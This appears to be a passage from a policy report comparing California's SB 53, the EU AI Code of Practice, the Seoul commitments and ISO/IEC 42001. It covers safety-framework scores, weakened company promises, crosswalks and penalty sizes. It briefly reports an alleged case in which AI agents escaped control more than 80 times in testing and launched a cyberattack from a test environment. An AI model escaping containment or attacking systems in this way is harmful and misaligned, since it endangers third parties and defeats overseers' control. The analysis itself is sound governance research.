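The compiler finds a requirement's minimum stringency by drafting the weakest document that would still comply and scoring it. On weight security, for example, xAI's August 2025 framework stated only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A sentence like that might well satisfy SB 53, which requires a description of security practices but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. It wouldn't satisfy the Code, which specifies the kinds of attacker the developer must be able to resist.

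Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) grades the text of SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. This is close to a score for the minimum the law requires, since the quality of the frameworks developers publish does not affect it.

To measure the current level, the compiler scores each covered company's framework on the same scale and reports the lowest, middle and highest scores. An average alone would not show that the law may bind one developer to detailed security measures and another to almost nothing.

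How easily a company can weaken a requirement whose content it wrote depends on who has to agree to the change, what the company has to explain, and how far it can lower the requirement.

| | SB 53 | The Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a weaker version | Nobody clearly | The AI Office, if the new version falls short of the Code | Nobody |
| What the company must explain | A public justification within 30 days of a material change | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed | The change, publicly |
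| How far the framework can fall | To a description of each topic | To the Code's minimum content, and no lower than the state of the art | To whatever thresholds the company chooses |

The state-of-the-art rule might prevent a signatory from dropping a good practice, even one the Code doesn't list. SB 53 has no such rule, and it seems to let a developer change its framework up to 30 days before publishing the new version. If the developer relied on the new version before publishing it, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken the framework on its website. It isn't clear from the statute which version would count.

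### What twelve companies had written by 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed measurement of the current level. It scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published theirs. The study came out in December 2025 and has since been revised.

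They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- **Identification:** how the company finds and models risks
- **Analysis:** how much risk it accepts and how it measures that
- **Treatment:** its safeguards and how it monitors them
- **Governance:** who decides and who checks the decision

Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75 percent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining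 it.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
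| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Best practices combined** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** |

The last row combines the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every best practice would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that much stronger frameworks are feasible. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking. The combined score is lowest in analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier AI.

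The 54 percent figure is probably somewhat generous. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that the raters set too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. That framework received the best score for both risk committees and external audits. They also note that 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

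Some of the individual criteria resemble topics in SB 53, and they show how much the current level varies:

| SB 53 topic | Nearest SaferAI criterion | Lowest scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Security measures | 0% (xAI, Naver) | 74% (Amazon) |
| Reviewing safeguards before release | Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 10% (xAI, Cohere) | 75% (six companies) |
| Responding to incidents | Escalation procedures | 10% or less (five companies) | 75% (NVIDIA) |

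Amazon's framework names particular encryption standards and has nearly three pages on security. If SB 53 applied to both Amazon and xAI, the same provision would hold Amazon to those measures but require very little of xAI.

Nearly every company left out certain subjects. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. None stated what probability of serious harm it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The Code protects evaluators who publish their findings, so on this point it seems to ask for more than any of the twelve had promised.

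The frameworks also defined disaster differently. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's casualty threshold is lower than either. A framework that used only the companies' figures would leave out some risks the statute covers, so here the law probably required some developers to broaden their frameworks.

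### Discretionary wording and weakened promises

Most of the frameworks describe who decides whether to release a model, but few commit the company to stopping. No company scored above 50 percent on promises to halt development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical capability level, but its leadership makes all final decisions and can accept the risks that remain.

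Several frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another company had already built an equally dangerous model without them, but it then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Clauses like these shrink a company's obligations when a competitor lowers its standards. The framework's text stays the same, so SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes does not apply, and the framework is easier to weaken than the table of amendment rules suggests.

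Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both made some commitments weaker or vaguer:

| Company and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement immediately | "We may notify" law enforcement |
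| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Its safety case "will be updated" after further testing | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeding up substantially from "historical rates" |

xAI had also put specific capability thresholds in its draft and removed them from the August version. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds to avoid the consequences, but readers had no published explanation to judge by. SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish one, though it doesn't require the reason to be a good one.

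Comparisons can also include old wording. The Future of Life Institute lists version 3.0 as Google DeepMind's framework, but its table still lists the company's three named councils, in entries marked as coming from version 2.0. A hurried reader could easily miss that label.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores measure what companies promised, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse. A company with strong safeguards scores badly if its framework is short, and a well-written framework earns too high a score if the company ignores it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

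The criteria also measure whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company can score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. The raters also used judgement, especially in choosing between 25 percent ("partially addressed") and 50 percent ("moderately addressed"). They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Rankings depend heavily on which documents the raters read. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI looked only at frameworks in 2025, while other ratings also count model cards and safety research. SaferAI's 2024 ratings used those wider sources too, so the difference between a company's 2024 and 2025 scores wouldn't show how much the company had changed.

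A narrow focus on frameworks is right for SB 53, but the researchers may have scored the wrong document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but they scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework rather than the policy, the law may hold Anthropic to a level below 34 percent. The rule against misleading statements would still apply to what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk elsewhere.

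The scores are also out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues did not score this version, though they contrast the long explanation Anthropic published with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The study therefore describes the frameworks as they stood just before SB 53 took effect. This makes it a useful baseline for measuring the law's influence, but a poor guide to what companies promise in December 2026.

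### When companies already do what a rule requires

A requirement can look strict but change nothing because every company already meets it. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on whether this is true of the Code's third draft in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance centre. They searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

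This undermines the claim that the draft asked for things no company could do, but it doesn't show that the Code merely describes normal practice. Even if five of more than a dozen companies have relevant passages, most could have none, and a relevant passage may not meet the requirement. The report does not claim to assess legal compliance. It also covers the draft but appeared a day after the final Code, so anyone using it has to check whether each measure is in the final version.

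A search for precedents can turn up weak passages. In its study, SaferAI gave 10 percent to a passage in which Google DeepMind mentioned the possibility of outside input on its safeguards but treated it as optional and advisory.

The effect of a requirement on a company that already meets it depends on what the company would do otherwise. Suppose a rule requires a score of 50, and one company scores 70 while another scores 20. The rule raises the second company's score by 30 points but doesn't change the first company's score now. If commercial pressure would later have pushed the first company down to 30, the rule then keeps its score 20 points higher. The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind make such backsliding a realistic concern.

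SB 53 gives weaker protection against companies weakening their safety practices because its minimum requirements are so low. It stops a company from abandoning or quietly ignoring its framework, but not from rewriting it. If a company never wrote a good practice into its framework, it can drop that practice without amending anything. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave the company almost no credit for it because its framework contained no such commitment.

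### The dispute over whether SB 53 sets a standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require companies' safety policies to be sufficient. According to ARI, a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a promise it regretted by publishing a new policy. ARI also argues that SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market.

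ARI is right about the last two points, though a company must justify a change and keep any promise in its own framework. The first point is more doubtful. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document announcing that the company does nothing contains no such protocols, so the Attorney General could argue that it isn't a framework. But the Assembly's phrase "whether and how" supports ARI's reading, and even on the stricter reading a company could comply with very weak protocols.

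ARI contrasted SB 53 with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and banned dangerous releases. The governor's rewrite removed both provisions, so the Code is now the better example of a regime that lets companies write their own frameworks but sets stricter minimum requirements.

Supporters of SB 53 largely accept that it sets no technical standard and defend it as a way of gathering evidence. Brookings describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument most fully. It argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind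 them, so that later rules can draw on it. The report calls the law a first step and says more should follow. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped lead the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from which SB 53 takes its principles.

The evidence argument is a good reason for publication. Outsiders noticed the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind only because both companies had published their frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. The argument is a weaker reason for setting no minimum standard, since a law could require both disclosure and a basic level of protection, at least for well-understood subjects such as security.

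The argument also depends on the disclosures being true. ARI quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that companies' claims need independent checks. SB 53 lost its planned audits before it passed, so checking depends mainly on whistleblowers, journalists and the Attorney General.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had launched from a test environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. SB 53 usually requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt. If the allegations are accurate, the state learned of many of these events through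 an investigation rather than through the disclosures that were supposed to inform later rules.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Requiring a lot of detail could raise the minimum standard, but California would probably need new legislation to reject a framework that is detailed but inadequate.

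### Whether binding promises reward vague writing

Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework therefore has a reason to change "outside experts will test each model for four weeks" to "we may invite outside experts where appropriate". A developer could break the first version just by running a week late, while the second would be hard to break. The firmer version brings the company no benefit under the statute. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, which gives developers another reason to draft cautiously.

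The evidence that this has happened is weak. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind published its vaguer version on 22 September, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Their lawyers may have expected the law, but the companies could equally have wanted more flexibility for other reasons. Anthropic's decision to write a separate and less comprehensive compliance document is stronger evidence, because a company worried about liability might do that. But Anthropic supported the bill, and it may have just wanted a document that followed the statute's list of topics.

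Companies also have reasons to use firmer wording. SaferAI and other raters deduct marks for "may" and "as appropriate", and customers or investors might notice. A company that promises little can avoid liability under SB 53, but it may still face legal trouble if it tells the public that everything is under control. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition law and alleges that the company misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments.

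A fair test of whether SB 53 weakened companies' commitments would compare each company's last framework before January 2026 with its later ones, sentence by sentence, and count how many firm commitments became discretionary. It would need to cover the legally binding document as well as the company's better-known policy, because even if a promise still appears in the policy, the company may have removed it from the binding document. Companies that publish frameworks but fall below SB 53's thresholds could serve as a comparison group, since they face the same ratings and commercial pressures without the law's penalty. If their wording weakened just as much, the law would probably not be the cause.

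Companies should have less incentive to write vaguely under the Code, because vague writing can itself be a breach and the AI Office can reject it. Above the Code's minimums they still have that incentive, since each further promise gives the AI Office one more thing to check. The rule that a framework must be at least state of the art limits this somewhat, but only if the Office knows what the best companies are doing and is willing to hold the others to it.

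## Comparing ISO management standards with AI safety rules

Like SB 53, ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation write much of the content itself and then follow it. It is also an obvious standard to name in the frameworks that the state laws require. But it is hard to compare with a safety rule, because it covers how an organisation manages its AI work and sets no limit on what a model may do.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

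Some parts of the standard are compulsory for any organisation that wants to conform, while others are optional or only give advice. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which tries to reconcile the standard with American and European texts, describes the structure:

| Part | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | The organisation's circumstances, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement | Required |
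| Annex A | 38 controls under nine objectives | Required unless the organisation justifies leaving a control out |
| Annex B | How to carry out the controls | Guidance |
| Annexes C and D | Sources of AI risk, such as a model's performance drifting over time, and use in different sectors | Information |

A control is a measure such as having an AI policy or documenting the data a system uses. The organisation works out its risks, chooses controls to reduce them, and writes a Statement of Applicability. According to Certify Consulting, which prepares companies for certification, this document lists every control in Annex A, marks each one as applicable or not, and gives the reason.

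An auditor can reject an exclusion that lacks a good reason. Matt Davies of SureCloud, a compliance software company, says he regularly sees Statements of Applicability that mark half of Annex A as "not applicable" without evidence, and that auditors check this first. Even when their exclusions are justified, two certified companies can follow quite different sets of controls. Anyone comparing them needs both Statements of Applicability, because the certificates alone don't show the difference.

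To get certified, an organisation hires an outside body to audit its management system. The certificate covers that system, within a scope the organisation has defined, but not any model. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026) explains that the organisation must also state its role in relation to the AI systems in scope. A company could therefore hold a certificate for how its personnel department uses AI tools, which would be no evidence about the models it trains.

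*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that two companion documents contain only guidance, so auditors don't certify anyone against them. ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to manage AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 describes how to assess an AI system's effects on people, society and the environment. They belong in the notes column of a crosswalk because neither creates an obligation.

### Following a risk assessment through both texts

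Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing AI risks. *How to carry out ISO 42001 AI risk assessments* (Thakkar, 2024) quotes the requirement to consider consequences "to the organization, individuals, and societies" and notes that the clause gives little detail about how to do so. According to a paraphrase by Cyberday, a compliance software company, the process must produce repeatable results, fit the organisation's own objectives and compare each risk with criteria set in advance. Schellman, which certifies companies, lists an impact assessment and risk treatment (choosing measures to deal with the risks) as further duties.

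The Code covers the same subject like this:

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company assess? | The AI systems within its chosen scope | Each model with systemic risk |
| Which dangers must it consider? | Those it identifies itself | At least weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| How does it test for them? | By its own method | By evaluating the model, usually with independent outsiders |
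| Who sets the acceptable level? | The company | The company, but the AI Office can reject it |
| What if the risk is too high? | The company treats the risk, or its managers accept it | The company may not release the model until the risk is acceptable |

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can give expert-level help with building a biological weapon. Under the developer's criteria, this risk is acceptable if safeguards block at least 90 percent of dangerous requests in testing. The safeguards block 93 percent, so the managers approve the release and record their reasons.

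An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the company had set criteria, followed its method, considered the harm to society and kept the records. On these facts the company would probably pass. The auditor could object if the criteria contradicted the company's own AI policy, but could not call 93 percent too low, because the standard sets no minimum safety level.

The Code doesn't set a percentage either, but this developer would struggle to comply with it. If 7 percent of dangerous requests get through and each attempt is independent, a user would need about 14 attempts on average to get an answer. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for users getting around safeguards, and the developer would have to justify its figure to the AI Office, which could reject it. In most cases, outside evaluators would also have tested the model.

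If the company's criteria had instead required 95 percent, it could lose its ISO certificate for releasing the model at 93 percent, unless its managers had formally accepted the extra risk. As under SB 53, the company faces this risk because it set itself a stricter requirement. By the earlier count of five decisions involved in stopping a release, a certified company keeps four, or 80 percent, the same share as under SB 53. A company that adopts the standard without seeking certification also judges its own compliance, so it keeps all five.

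### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 of the Act specifies that this means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

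The two definitions can lead to very different assessments of the same model. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a cyberattack that causes €10 billion in damage, and the developer expects to pay €20 million of that because of lawsuits. The expected loss is €100 million for the public but only €200,000 for the developer. If releasing the model would bring in €5 million, the release serves the developer's financial objectives well. ISO's definition also includes good outcomes, so an assessment could list the cyber skills that make the model dangerous as an opportunity.

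In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this a conceptual gap that no extra annex to the ISO standard could close. In their view, ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people outside it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, made much the same criticism of ISO's AI work.

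Nannini and colleagues are right about the definition but slightly overstate their case about the standard. Clause 6.1.2 mentions individuals and societies, so the developer in the example could not leave the €100 million out of its assessment, but it could still decide how much weight to give that figure. An organisation whose stated objectives include protecting the public might weigh it heavily, and would then reach much the same result as under the Act.

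ISO/IEC 42005 might narrow the gap because it focuses on effects on people. Nannini and colleagues consider it closer in spirit to the European approach but leave open whether it can bridge the gap. It is guidance, so it could do so only for companies that choose to follow it.

The mismatch makes some matches in a crosswalk look closer than they are. Both texts require a "risk assessment" that applies "criteria" and leads to measures against the risk, so a person or AI model that compiles the crosswalk by matching vocabulary may well record a full match. Adding columns for whose losses count and who sets the limit helps prevent this, because they make it clear that the risk-assessment row is a partial match.

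### What a match in a crosswalk means

The best-known crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from NIST, the American government's standards institute, which also publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The crosswalk goes through the framework item by item and lists related parts of the ISO text. Two of its rows show how loose the relation can be:

| NIST framework item | Matched part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What could still be missing |
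|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources set by risk priorities | Guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff | A list of the company's AI systems |
| Retire AI systems safely | Guidance on operating and monitoring a system | A procedure for shutting one down |

Both matches are to Annex B, which only advises on how to carry out the controls in Annex A, and a company may have excluded the control in question. A match means only that the two texts deal with related subjects, so a company that follows one may not have complied with the other. NIST worked from the final draft of the ISO standard, so a user should check each reference against the published version.

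The draft of EN 18286, a new European standard for quality management under the AI Act, has a similar table in an annex, showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). This correspondence does not make the two standards equivalent. The Commission asked for the new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

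Grading makes these tables more useful. Here is a short crosswalk from the Code to ISO/IEC 42001, graded by whether a certified developer would already have done what the Code requires:

| Obligation in the Code | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate responsibility for systemic risk | Leadership clause | Partial |
| Give the people responsible enough resources | Support clause | Partial |
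| Assess the systemic risks of each model | Planning and operation clauses | Partial |
| Use independent outside evaluators | None | None |
| Release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable | Risk treatment | None, because managers can accept the remaining risk |

ISO management standards and AI safety rules match most closely on organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's eighth commitment, which requires a developer to divide risk work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report finds that this division reflects practice in other safety-critical industries. A developer with a working ISO management system would probably already have most of these roles, though perhaps under other names and without the computing power that the Code requires for them.

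The matches are also partial when the comparison starts from ISO/IEC 42001. The Code applies to models with systemic risk, so a developer could follow it fully and still have no process for assessing the AI tools its own staff use.

Nannini and colleagues recommend two separate comparisons of the ISO texts, one with the Act's duties for high-risk systems and one with its duties for general-purpose models. This would prevent the common mistake of treating a close match with the quality-management rules for a hiring tool as evidence that a developer has tested a frontier model for systemic risk.

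### European standards in December 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites these standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow them gain the Act's presumption of conformity. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems. JRC confirms that the request excludes the duties on general-purpose models.

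Work on the standards ran late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. In the regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the European Union (2026) acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

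CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of these standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonised standard in July, but companies could not rely on it for the presumption of conformity until October. The standards on risk management, data quality, bias and cybersecurity were still working drafts in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

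Frontier developers have no harmonised standard for their duties under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. Article 40 allows such standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission chose to try the Code first. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission's list of requested standards still includes none for these models, so for now the Code fills the role that a standard might. A developer that also sells a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, could use EN 18286 for that product.

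The "EN" before a standard's number means only that CEN or CENELEC has adopted the text. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is identical to the ISO guidance on risk management and gives no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 gives none either, because the Commission asked for EN 18286 instead.

Standards for general-purpose models could come faster if the EU changes its procedures. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed cutting the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Four years is still a long time in frontier AI. A standard requested in January 2027 would be ready in January 2031 if it took the proposed average.

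### The case for management standards and the case against

Management standards cover organisations that AI safety laws leave out. ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets no minimum size, so a hospital can adopt it, as can a start-up below every compute and revenue threshold.

ISO standards are also stable, and a company can use the same one in many countries. The text of ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, whereas New York rewrote its frontier AI law within months of first signing it. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the ISO text without changes, so a company that conforms in one country does not have to start again in India. Anyone compiling a comparison should therefore count the ISO and Indian versions as one set of obligations.

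The strongest argument for ISO management standards is that they can be audited. An outsider checks whether the company follows its procedures, which nobody routinely does under SB 53. This matters most in governance, where SaferAI found the widest gap between typical safety frameworks and the best practices. Requiring companies to name who is responsible for a risk, and auditing whether those people do the work, would improve several of those frameworks even without any safety thresholds.

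The main objection is that a company can conform while setting its own risk criteria. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes this as part of the design, in which the standard governs an organisation's processes, while context, contracts or law must define unacceptable risk. This division is reasonable when a law does define it. But US state laws on frontier models also let the developer set the acceptable level, so a company could satisfy both the standard and those laws without ever facing an outside limit.

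JRC similarly objects that requirements can be too abstract to verify. It wants European standards to require companies to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work. It also notes that existing international standards don't address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. So the stability of these standards, which suits a hospital, may be a weakness for frontier AI.

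JRC concedes, however, that standards may be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every system and need not prescribe particular safeguards. EN 18286 combines the two approaches. It has much the same form as ISO/IEC 42001, with clauses on management responsibility, planning, support and review, but its draft defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, so its aim comes from the law. The objection therefore applies mainly to letting a company choose its own target, and much less to management systems in general. A future standard for general-purpose models could use the same form and take its risk limits from a regulator.

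Somebody would still have to choose those limits. The European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, observed when opening an inquiry into how the Commission oversees AI standards that standards bodies have to make choices about safety and rights as well as technical decisions. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks for a more open process. Industry experts may understand the technology best, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

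### Comparing a text that few people have read

The Code, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments are free to read, but ISO sells its standards, so many comparisons rely on summaries, often from companies that sell certification or compliance software. Even the reported number of controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 varies. Gierl and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* give 38, GSDC's *The ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer* gives 37, and Bastion, a compliance company, gives 39.

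Miscounting a control does little harm, but other mistakes affect the result. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) labels both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 as certifiable. A compiler who trusted that label for ISO/IEC 23894 would record a whole document of advice as auditable requirements. Cyberday's paraphrase puts strategic objectives first, while Thakkar's quotation explicitly mentions individuals and societies. Someone who read only a summary without those words might conclude that the standard ignores harm to the public.

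European law offers a way around the paywall for some standards. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, and the European Commission (2024) has acknowledged that people may request them under its access-to-documents rules. This should make EN 18286 easier to obtain, although its German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still costs at least €149.80. The ruling doesn't help readers of ISO/IEC 42001, because it is not a harmonised standard.

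A compiler who can't get the full text should record which summary supports each row and leave the match ungraded where the exact wording matters. Buying a copy is better, because the compiler can then check every clause number and "shall".

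## Legal force, outside checks and legal tests of equivalence

A company that stops following ISO/IEC 42001 can lose its certificate, and one that breaks SB 53 can face a civil penalty. A company that breaks the Seoul commitments faces no penalty, though it may lose some goodwill. A comparison has to record these consequences separately from what each text requires, because a strict requirement may have no one to enforce it.

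### A scale of legal force

Five levels are enough to place the documents compared here, from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What can follow a breach | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Promise with no sanction | Public criticism | Seoul commitments |
| 2. Voluntary standard with certification | A certifier withdraws the certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 3. Voluntary code tied to a binding act | The regulator may conclude that the company has broken the act | The Code |
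| 4. Statute with civil penalties up to a fixed amount | The state sues and a court sets the penalty | SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws from 2027 |
| 5. Statute with fines that grow with revenue | The regulator fines the company or restricts the model | Article 55 of the AI Act |

The Code is the hardest to place, because nobody can fine a company just for breaking it. Suppose a signatory takes five weeks to report a death when the Code allows ten days. The AI Act requires only that companies report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the Commission would have to find that five weeks was an undue delay. The missed deadline would be strong evidence, but the company could still argue that the delay was justified. If it lost, it would face the Act's fines, which are much larger than SB 53's. A crosswalk should therefore give the Code's wording level 3 and the AI Act duty behind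 it level 5.

The Code helps a signatory demonstrate compliance. It can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. Frontier developers still have no harmonised standard to follow, but one would protect a company more, because the Commission would have to presume compliance unless there was evidence to the contrary.

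Legal force also varies within a single document. In the text passed by the California Legislature, the penalty section applies only to large developers and covers four kinds of breach:

- failing to publish or send a compliant document
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow the company's own framework

Some clauses have no force at all, such as one that "encouraged, but not required" companies to report incidents involving less powerful models.

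Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, but an employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue personally and may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Whistleblower protection is therefore one of the more enforceable parts of the law, but a table that gave SB 53 a single score for legal force would hide this.

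SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. Someone comparing the law's effect on two companies may need to know whether either has such a contract.

### What the penalties mean for a company with $20 billion in revenue

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once that revenue exceeds €500 million. The Commission can impose the fine only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

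| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Earlier draft of SB 53, one violation | $10 million | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The California State Assembly analysis records the cut in the penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting. Even $10 million would have been small for a company of this size. Illinois sets a smaller penalty for one of its duties. A large developer that operates there without a current disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is about ten minutes of this company's revenue.

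The total penalty under SB 53 depends on how courts count violations, which the statute doesn't specify. If a company breaks the same promise in its framework for 80 different models, a court might count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 80, with a maximum of $80 million. The larger figure is 0.4 percent of revenue, less than a seventh of the European maximum.

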